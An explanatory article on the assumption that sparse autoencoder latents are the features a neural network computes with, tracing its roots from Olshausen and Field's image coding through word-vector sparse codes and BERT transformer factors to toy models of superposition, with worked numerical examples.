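# The assumption that sparse autoencoder latents are the features a neural network uses: its origin and early evidence

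## What the assumption says and what could test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. People can often say what a nonzero entry responds to, such as legal terms or apostrophes. Since 2023, much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, has treated these entries as the variables that the larger network computes with. This is an assumption, because SAE training rewards an accurate and sparse rewriting of the numbers but doesn't check what the larger network does with them.

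### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It has a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list for the next layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models. In the smaller one, Pythia-70M, the vector passed between layers has 512 entries.

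A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is one entry in the layer's activation vector. The vector (2, 1) is an arrow that goes two steps right and one step up, and a vector of 512 numbers is the same kind of arrow with more axes. Each neuron is one axis, but a direction can also point anywhere between the axes. The distance an activation vector reaches along a direction is a weighted sum of all the vector's entries, so a direction can track something that the network spreads over many neurons.

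Researchers want units smaller than a layer because knowing that a layer matters for an answer reveals little about what it contributes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, switched off the parts of five language models that mattered most for each of six tasks. When the parts were whole blocks of a layer, removing a task's own parts lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the parts chosen for other tasks. With single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points (both figures come from one of the paper's two methods for selecting parts). So neurons are small enough, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

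A feature here is a variable that the network represents and computes with. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be the sum of separate directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If so, a method that splits the sum back into those directions would give researchers the features they are looking for.

### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

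The SAE is an attempt at such a method. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers c:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one row for each latent, that is, for each hidden unit of the SAE. Each row produces a weighted sum of the entries of x, b adds an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The entries of c are the activations of the latents. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

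x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are directions, one for each of the m latents. Together they form the dictionary, which is overcomplete if it has more directions than x has entries. Training runs many activation vectors through the SAE and adjusts W, b and the directions to lower the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of c, the sum of its absolute values, multiplied by a number α that the researcher chooses. A larger α makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Researchers would like to limit L0, the count of nonzero entries, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

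Every direction must have length one. Otherwise training could double each direction and halve each activation, which would halve the penalty and leave x̂ unchanged.

The loss can be calculated by hand for an SAE with two input dimensions and three latents. In this example, the input is x = (2, 1), and the directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of W equal the directions, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and every offset is −0.05. The weighted sums are 2, 1 and −2. Adding the offsets gives 1.95, 0.95 and −2.05, and ReLU sets the last to zero, so c = (1.95, 0.95, 0). L0 is 2 and L1 is 2.9. The decoder returns 1.95 × (1, 0) + 0.95 × (0, 1) = (1.95, 0.95). Each entry is off by 0.05, so the squared error is 0.005. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.29 and the loss is 0.295.

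Without the offsets, the rebuilt vector would be exact, but the loss would rise to 0.3 because L1 would be 3. The L1 penalty pulls activations slightly below the values that give the best reconstruction.

Real SAEs do the same on a much larger scale. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the largest SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which only around 100 are active at a time.

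### Four claims in one

"The latents are the network's features" combines four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The existence claim is that activation vectors are well approximated by a sparse code. Researchers test it by measuring the reconstruction error at a given L0, or by feeding x̂ back into the network and measuring how much its predictions change. Both tests measure how good the approximation is, and this can vary widely within one model. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that published SAEs with about 100 active latents per token left between 6% (at the earliest layer) and 53% (at layer 22) of the variance on their prompts unexplained. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguished a weak and a strong reading of the idea that networks represent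 things as directions. There is a good deal of evidence for the weak reading, that networks represent some things this way. The strong reading is that they represent everything this way, which a long list of successful examples does not establish.

A sparse code can be accurate even if no one can interpret it. The interpretability claim is that people can also say what each latent responds to. Smith treats the two as logically independent, since a network might work mostly with linear features that people find very hard to understand. To test interpretability, researchers usually collect passages on which a latent is active, have a person or a language model describe what it responds to, and check whether the description predicts the latent's activation on new text.

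A good score should be compared with a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports readable latents from networks whose weights are still random, so their readability cannot come from anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found baselines that match fully trained SAEs on all the standard metrics.

The uniqueness claim is that training finds one definite set of directions, not one of many that would do as well. This could be false even if every latent is readable. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a simple case where it fails in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one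 for each combination, and use only one. Both dictionaries are readable and rebuild the data, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty.

To see why, let (1, 0) stand for blue and (0, 1) for square in the hand-worked example. If we replace d₃ with a direction along (2, 1), that latent alone can rebuild x with an activation of about 2.2. The loss falls from 0.295 to about 0.22, even though the network in the example has no separate variable for blue squares.

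Cunningham and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the directions that generated a dataset. Barez and colleagues add that the original directions must overlap little. With heavy overlap, several sparse codes can produce the same vector, and they think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. This is a problem for SAEs, which are used because directions overlap.

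Researchers can test uniqueness by retraining the SAE from a different random start, or with a different dictionary size, and comparing the results. To do this, they need a rule for when two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the obvious rules can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every vector exactly. Two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but be active in perfect proportion on every input. A second kind of experiment uses ground-truth features, which the researchers know in advance, usually because they built the data. This can show whether the directions are correct as well as whether they recur, but nobody has a list of ground-truth features for an ordinary language model.

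The use claim is that later parts of the network compute with the quantities that the latents measure. It can fail even if every training run returns the same readable dictionary. In the earlier example of x = (2, 1), if the next layer reads only the first entry, the latent for "square" is still accurate, readable and stable, but the network does not use it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points to a less obvious gap, between linear representation and linear accessibility. A quantity can be present in the vector as a direction without the next layer being able to read it off efficiently. The design of ordinary SAEs assumes both linear representation and linear accessibility.

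The network may also use broader features than the SAE's latents represent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the category the network uses. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones.

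Testing whether a network uses a latent requires changing the latent's value and running the later layers on the result. Ablation sets the latent to zero, which removes its term cᵢdᵢ from the activation vector. Steering sets it to a chosen high value, and patching sets it to the value it takes on another sentence. Barez and colleagues list three criteria: removing the latent should remove the concept from the output, activating it alone should produce the concept, and the effect should be confined to that concept.

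The result of an ablation test can depend on which latents are ablated. Li and Subramani gave Gemma-2-2B sentences in which one of two named people hands something over and the model must supply the recipient's name. Ablating the 256 latents that mattered in at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%. When they instead ablated the top tenth of the latents they had scored for influence on each sentence, the log-probability of the correct name dropped by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The drop is good evidence that the output depends on those directions taken together, but weaker evidence that each latent is one of the network's own variables, because a different dictionary could divide up the same part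 of the vector and pass the same test.

### How "latent" became "feature"

Inconsistent use of the word "feature" has made these claims hard to keep apart. Cunningham and colleagues first distinguish "ground truth network features", the unknown directions inside the language model, from "dictionary features", the directions the SAE learns. They aim for each ground truth feature to have a close match among the dictionary features. Later in the paper, they often call the learned directions just "features". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, uses the word for the unknown vectors that its authors believe explain the activations. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines a feature as the activation of a single latent.

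Under that last definition, any SAE finds features, even a useless one. Readers who have the older meaning in mind will take the claim that an SAE finds features as a discovery about the network.

Researchers still treat single latents as meaningful features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which uses latents to keep harmful behaviour from spreading during fine-tuning, justifies this by citing the decoder's sum of directions. Li and Subramani note that latents are "commonly interpreted as features used by the model during its computation", and they use the name "feature circuits" for circuits built from latents. They warn in their limitations section that such units are not necessarily natural to the model in the way that neurons are. Smith, looking back on the 2024 essay, called the underlying view "SAE realism" and judged that it had been extremely widespread but very rarely spelled out. That made the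 hypothesis hard to criticise, because anyone could defend it by loosening the meaning of "feature".

Some authors now define "feature" and "latent" differently. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reserve "feature" for a ground-truth concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. Suvorikova and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. Their work depends on it because they ask whether two latents capture the same feature, which makes sense as a question only if a latent is not already a feature.

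Separating latents from features also makes it possible to doubt whether particular latents are features. Some are active on more than 10% of tokens, and a few on more than half, which is odd for a sparse code. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined whether these latents reflect real computation in the network or are by-products of training the SAE. Its title implies that calling a latent a feature requires evidence.

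## Sparse codes for images, word vectors and BERT, 1996 to 2021

The method behind SAEs began in the study of vision, where researchers could check the directions it learned against recordings from living brains. Language researchers adopted the method, but they have no equivalent recordings to check against.

### Image patches and the visual cortex

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each has a receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that excites it, which is usually a small edge or bar with a particular position, angle and width. In the early 1990s several groups tried to derive these properties from the statistics of ordinary photographs, but none obtained a full set of patterns with all three.

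Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), succeeded by asking for sparsity. They treated an image patch P as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimise

cost = ‖P − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ(S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …)

Like the SAE loss, this adds a sparsity penalty to a reconstruction error. The function S gives a smaller penalty when the activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. The constant σ sets the scale, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value, which gives the L1 penalty, and all three led to similar results. The main difference from an SAE is that there is no encoder. For every patch, an iterative procedure searches for the coefficients that minimize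 this sum, and the patterns change slightly only after that search.

They first ran the method on artificial images whose parts they knew: single pixels, striped gratings, and small overlapping stripes that fade at the edges. Starting from random patterns, it recovered the parts in all three cases. They then trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten landscape photographs of the American Northwest. Nearly all the learned patterns were local and had preferred angles and scales, like receptive fields. The sparse codes rebuilt the patches with an error of 10% of the image variance.

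Olshausen and Field measured the shape of the patterns to compare them with real cells. The average pattern was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. It covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling), compared with about 1.5. They called these averages "reasonably similar" but did not match individual patterns to individual cells.

The cortex recordings were an independent check, because other researchers had made them, in work going back to 1968, and nothing in the cost function rewards a resemblance to them. The match was not guaranteed, since principal components analysis, which looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, did not produce it. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and most of them did not resemble any known receptive field.

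The 1996 dictionary had fewer patterns than a patch has pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined dictionaries with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. Such patterns overlap, so they compete to represent the same part of an image, and the penalty keeps only those needed. Each coefficient therefore depends on its competitors and is no longer a plain weighted sum of the pixels. Olshausen and Field suggested that this competition might explain why simple cells also depart slightly from weighted sums. A basic SAE encoder has no such competition, because it computes each latent from its own weighted sum.

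In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) described the 1996 match as qualitative and imperfect. An earlier algorithm by Rehn and Sommer minimised the number of active units instead of their average activity, and Zylberberg and colleagues' network also let only a few units be active at a time. Both reproduced the full range of receptive field shapes recorded in macaque monkeys, including small spots with no orientation. In *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) tried a model in which the parts of an image hide one another instead of adding up. It also predicted many edge-like receptive fields, but with a much sparser code. Edge-like receptive fields are therefore weak evidence that the brain represents images as sums of parts. According to *Neural correlates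 of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019), recent evidence also suggests that activity in the visual cortex may be less sparse than researchers had thought.

Olshausen and Field tested the existence claim on image patches instead of activation vectors, and the 10% error supports it. They tested the uniqueness claim on artificial images, where conditions were favourable because the images really were sparse sums of known parts. Their comparison with the cortex comes close to testing the use claim, since simple cells are working parts of the brain that pass their output on. But it covers only what the cells respond to, not what later areas do with that output.

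### Why the codes became nonnegative

The coefficients in the 1996 model can be negative, so patterns can cancel each other out. In *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), Hoyer objected that this goes against the intuition that parts combine into a whole. Neurons also cannot fire at negative rates. An earlier method that allowed only nonnegative numbers had divided pictures of faces into parts such as lips, noses and eyes. Hoyer combined this constraint with a sparsity penalty. SAEs apply the constraint only to the code, using ReLU, which never returns a negative activation.

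Hoyer tested the effect of the penalty on images of 3 × 3 pixels built from ten known parts: six single bars, and four double bars each made of two neighbouring single bars. Without the penalty, the nonnegative method found at best the six single bars, which are enough to rebuild every image perfectly. With the penalty, it found all ten parts.

The penalty favours double bars because one activation can replace two. It would also favour them if the images were built only from single bars and neighbouring bars often appeared together. The double bars would then be a mistake, like the latent for blue squares in the previous section.

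### Readable dimensions in word vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from large collections of text, so that words which appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs. People usually cannot say what a single number in the vector stands for, as with single neurons in a language model.

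Several groups used sparse codes to make word vectors readable. Murphy and colleagues (2012) factorised counts of which words occur together into sparse, nonnegative parts. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) fitted sparse codes to existing word vectors with an L1 penalty. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an autoencoder to produce the codes, which makes their system a close precursor of current SAEs.

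They wanted sparse and nonnegative codes because people tend to describe an object by naming a few properties it has and leaving out the many it lacks. A description of Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but is unlikely to mention that it has no Statue of Liberty.

SPINE turns a 300-entry word vector into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on 15,000 common words and replaced the L1 penalty with two others. The first penalizes any hidden unit whose average activation rises above 0.15. The second pushes each activation towards 0 or 1 by penalizing values in between.

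They then gave crowd workers a word intrusion test. For each dimension, workers saw the four words that scored highest on it and an intruder that scored low on it but high on another dimension, and had to pick the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With GloVe, workers found the intruder for 23% of the dimensions of the original vectors, 28% of those in Faruqui and colleagues' codes and 68% of those in SPINE's. With word2vec, the figures were 26%, 42% and 75%.

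The comparison somewhat favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score for the coherence of a unit's top words, while limiting the reconstruction error. They ran the other method with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for a word-similarity task. The gap is still large, and the original vectors did little better than chance.

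Subramanian and colleagues also showed that readability can be a misleading goal. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the units became more readable, but the codes became much worse as inputs to other programs. In the extreme case of one unit for every word, each unit would be perfectly clear, but the code would only list the vocabulary.

At the chosen size, classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and news topics did about as well with SPINE's codes as with the original vectors, and often better. The codes therefore keep most of the useful information, which supports the existence claim. The intrusion test supports the interpretability claim. Neither result bears on the use claim, since the classifiers were new programs trained on the codes.

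### Word senses as a weighted sum

SPINE often gave the different meanings of a word to different units. The word "remote", for example, activated one unit for villages, one for mountainous country and one for buttons and keyboards. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already proposed an explanation of how a single vector can hold several meanings. For the word "tie", their claim is that

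v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

Here v_tie1 is the vector that the clothing sense would have received if every occurrence of it in the text had been marked as a separate word. The other terms stand for other senses, such as a drawn match, and none of the weights is negative.

They derived the claim from a simple model of how text arises. The model represents the topic of each short stretch of text as a vector c, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. It then draws n words, each with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the vector for word w, so words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c are more likely.

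Someone who sees the words can work backwards to the topic with Bayes' rule. If we know only that the stretch contains the word w, the expected topic is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

where I is the identity matrix. If we know all n words, the expected topic is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Averaging this over every stretch that contains w must give the same answer as knowing only w. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

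v_w ≈ A × (the average vector of the words in stretches that contain w)

The matrix A is the same for every word. Now suppose that w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times. A fraction f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of the stretches use the first sense, so the average on the right is a mixture in that proportion. Multiplying by A preserves the mixture:

v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s1 + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s2

If "tie" meant clothing 750 times and a drawn match 250 times, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. On this account, a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors because one vector has to summarise all the contexts where the word occurs. The argument would not apply to a model that gives each occurrence its own vector.

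Arora and colleagues tested the predicted sum with artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. The original words' vectors served as the true sense vectors, so they could compare the predicted sum with the trained vector. They compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and close to 0 for random vectors with this many dimensions.

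The average similarity for GloVe was 0.91 with both 10 and 1,000 pairs. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. With the group's own embedding method, the average was 0.90 for 10 pairs and 0.72 for 1,000. Even at a similarity of 0.91, the squared error was 29% of the predicted vector's squared length.

For real words, they estimated the sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a database of English words. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76. It would be much lower for a random vector.

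These are good tests of whether senses add up. They do not test whether sparse coding can find the senses, because Arora and colleagues supplied the sense vectors themselves. Finding them is harder, since infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v_tie, even if the weights are known. Their solution was to make all words share one stock of directions, which they called atoms of discourse:

v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + α_w,2 A₂ + … + α_w,m Aₘ + η_w

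At most k of the coefficients can be nonzero, and η_w is the remaining error. Arora and colleagues wrote that "one can hope" for atoms that each correspond to a narrow topic, but the theorem does not cover this. A clothing atom, for example, would point towards "shoe" and "jacket", so it could represent the clothing sense of "tie".

They settled on about 2,000 atoms, with at most five for each word. The five atoms for "tie" had these words among their nearest neighbours:

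- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, baritone

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues reported that the last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes. The limit of five atoms applied to every word, however many senses it had. Letting the limit vary brought no clear improvement, and raising it often added atoms that matched none of the word's senses.

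They chose a dictionary size of 2,000 atoms by repeating the procedure from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another, so merging the two sets and removing duplicates left a set of about the same size. This is early evidence for the uniqueness claim, though only at a dictionary size they picked for this kind of agreement. They also discarded around 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

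SPINE describes the same kind of vector with a much less sparse code. Its limit of 0.15 on average activation allows the equivalent of 150 fully active units per word, compared with at most five atoms here. People can read both dictionaries, so we cannot use readability to decide which, if either, is the right description.

Arora and colleagues also compared their method with human judgment, in a test they called a police lineup. The test used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. College students had described each sense with eight related words, such as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark" for one sense of "bat". The task was to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When the method picked four senses, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers and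 had used English for 7 to 10 years performed similarly.

The atoms account for only part of this result. The method also compared each candidate sense with the word's whole vector, because WordNet has far more than 2,000 senses and the atoms are too coarse to separate them all.

The study therefore tested the existence and interpretability claims, and its repeated runs partly addressed uniqueness. It could not test whether a network uses the features, because no later layers take word2vec and GloVe vectors as input.

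*xSense* (Chang, Chi and colleagues, 2018) used an autoencoder modelled on SPINE and equated its decoder directions with Arora and colleagues' atoms, because both methods rebuild a word vector as a weighted sum. The shared formula does not guarantee that the two methods find the same directions. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) fitted nonnegative sparse codes to word vectors and offered the resulting "word factors" as a way to visualise them. Olshausen co-wrote that paper, and he and Yubei Chen then applied the same approach to a language model.

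### Transformer factors in BERT

BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. It is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all later language models. Unlike word2vec, it computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word at each layer, so "left" can have one vector in "he left the house" and another in "his left hand". The version in this study has 12 layers and vectors with 768 entries.

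Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, stated as a hypothesis that BERT's activation vectors are sparse sums of elementary directions, which they called transformer factors:

x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

Here x is an activation vector, the columns of Φ are the factors, and α is a sparse code. The remainder ε is random noise, which they assumed to be small compared with x.

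Yun and colleagues cited the work on word vectors as a precedent, but Arora and colleagues' derivation does not apply to BERT. It assumes that a word has the same vector everywhere it occurs, whereas BERT produces a separate vector for each occurrence. Yun and colleagues also pointed to BERT's skip connections, which add each layer's result to the vector that layer received. A vector at layer 8 should therefore contain contributions from all the layers below. This is a reason to expect a sum, but not to expect that the sum is sparse or that its coefficients are nonnegative.

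They fitted a single dictionary to the vectors from all layers, because the contributions carry over from layer to layer. Training alternated between two steps. First, an iterative algorithm held the dictionary fixed and found the nonnegative codes that minimised the squared error plus an L1 penalty. They then held the codes fixed and adjusted the dictionary slightly to reduce the squared error, giving less weight to frequent words so that words like "the" would not dominate. The objective is close to that of an SAE, but, as in the work on images, there is no encoder.

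With a dictionary shared across layers, Yun and colleagues could follow one factor through the network. They defined a factor's importance score at a layer as the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients there. Factors whose scores peaked in early layers usually matched one meaning of a word, while those that peaked later matched patterns across phrases or longer passages. One later-peaking factor responds to measurements given in two units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 passages at layers 4 and 6 fitted this description, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Yun and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they computed the same scores for single entries of the vectors.

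The "importance score" measures how strongly a factor is present at a layer. A factor could have a high score even if no later layer used it, so the name can be misleading.

Their most precise result concerns factor 30, which responds to "left" as a verb. They took sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. At layer 0 the factor's average coefficient was the same for the verb as for other uses. The averages differed at layer 2, and by layer 4 the coefficient alone was almost enough to tell the verb from other uses. A simple classifier using only this coefficient reached an F1 score of 96.5, where F1 combines the share of its "verb" answers that were right with the share of verbs it found. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagging program scored 94.1.

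The 0.2-point lead over the fine-tuned model means little, because that model had learned to label every kind of word, while the classifier only had to make one decision about one word. Yun and colleagues also chose the factor after seeing that its top passages all used "left" as a verb. Still, it is striking that a dictionary trained without labels contains one coefficient that draws the distinction as well as a network trained to label words. The human labels also make this a test against ground truth, though for only one factor.

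For most other factors, the evidence consists of the passages with the highest coefficients and a description Yun and colleagues wrote after reading them. Some descriptions look too broad. They labelled factor 99 "past tense", but all 15 passages listed for it are about a reviewer, publication or company rating, describing or releasing something, such as *Rolling Stone* ranking a song. The factor might respond to the past tense in general or only to this kind of sentence, and the top passages are consistent with both.

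They checked one description more carefully by editing the text. Factor 35 was supposed to detect several adjectives in a row, and its coefficient was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Replacing these with other positive adjectives gave 9.2, with negative ones 8.2, and with neutral ones 6.2. Masking all but one of the four adjectives gave 5.3, and an unrelated sentence gave 0. These results broadly support the description, but if the factor detected only consecutive adjectives, its coefficient should not drop by a third when the adjectives are neutral. It probably also responds to the strong opinions typical of reviews.

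For factors that depend on longer passages, Yun and colleagues masked random words and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each word contributed to the factor's coefficient. One factor responds to repeated phrases, and another to the opening of a biography.

All of these experiments change the text and measure the effect on the factor. Yun and colleagues did not ablate or steer any factor, so their results do not show whether BERT's later layers use factor 30 when they process the word "left". They tested the interpretability claim. They assumed the existence claim when they took ε to be small, and they did not compare dictionaries from different training runs, which would have tested uniqueness. This was enough for their stated purpose of building a visualisation tool. The SAE papers of 2022 and 2023 that cite their work had a more ambitious aim, to recover the features of the network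 itself.

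## Superposition in toy networks, 2022

Yun and colleagues could interpret many of BERT's transformer factors, but they did not explain why a network would store its variables along overlapping directions instead of giving each one its own neuron. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard proposed an explanation that grew out of a puzzle about image classifiers and became the main argument for training SAEs.

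### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody has found an underlying property shared by cats and cars that would explain this. The neuron seems to respond to two unrelated features. Someone who sees it activate can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, or tell from its connections which of the two a later neuron responds to.

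A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "cat" along the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "car" along (0.7, −0.7). Each feature changes both neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes would separate cats from cars perfectly. Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and quotes a glossary in which the researcher Neel Nanda notes that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but not the reverse.

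The difference matters for SAEs because only superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, another image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons. This is evidence that neurons are the wrong axes for AlexNet. But principal components are perpendicular and never outnumber the neurons, so the result doesn't show whether AlexNet uses superposition.

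### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show whether superposition happens. The input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads feature i by computing how far h extends along Wᵢ. It then adds an offset from b and applies ReLU.

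The toy network reverses the order of an SAE. The long sparse list, x, comes first and holds the features, and h corresponds to the activation vector from which an SAE would have to recover them.

Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs themselves. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They chose sparse inputs because most things in the world are rare: most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which stands for how much a real network would gain by representing it. Importance sets the weight of the feature's error in the loss:

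loss = the sum, over all inputs and features, of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

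A network without the ReLU never does this. However sparse the inputs, it keeps as many features as it has dimensions, choosing the most important. To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues wrote the loss of the linear network as two competing terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features with directions of length one. The second term, called interference, grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular. Once the linear network has used up its dimensions, representing an extra feature always increases interference by at least as much as it reduces the first term.

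ReLU changes the second term. If only feature i is active, with size 1, its interference with feature j becomes

Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This is zero if the two directions point away from each other, or if they overlap slightly and a negative offset bⱼ cancels the overlap. In both cases, interference causes no error as long as features are active one at a time, which high sparsity mostly ensures.

In the smallest case, a network with two features and one dimension can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The last option fails when both features are active, because equal activations cancel out. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each option and also trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. In both the calculations and the trained networks, the best option changed abruptly as sparsity and relative importance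 varied.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with each group perpendicular to the others. They thought this structure might be "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy network.

### Five features in a plane

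The pentagon consists of five unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is cos 72° = 0.309 for two neighbouring vectors and cos 144° = −0.809 for two non-neighbouring vectors. Setting every offset to −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours.

If only feature 1 is active, with size 1, the five weighted sums are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Adding the offset gives 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118 and 0, so after ReLU the network returns 0.69 for feature 1, which is too low, and 0 for the other four. Elhage and colleagues note that trained networks adjust the lengths of their directions to compensate. In this example, a length of 1.2 and an offset of −0.45 would bring the output for feature 1 back to about 1.

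If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active, the output for each is 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1.0, because the overlap cancels the offset. The outputs for the other three features are zero.

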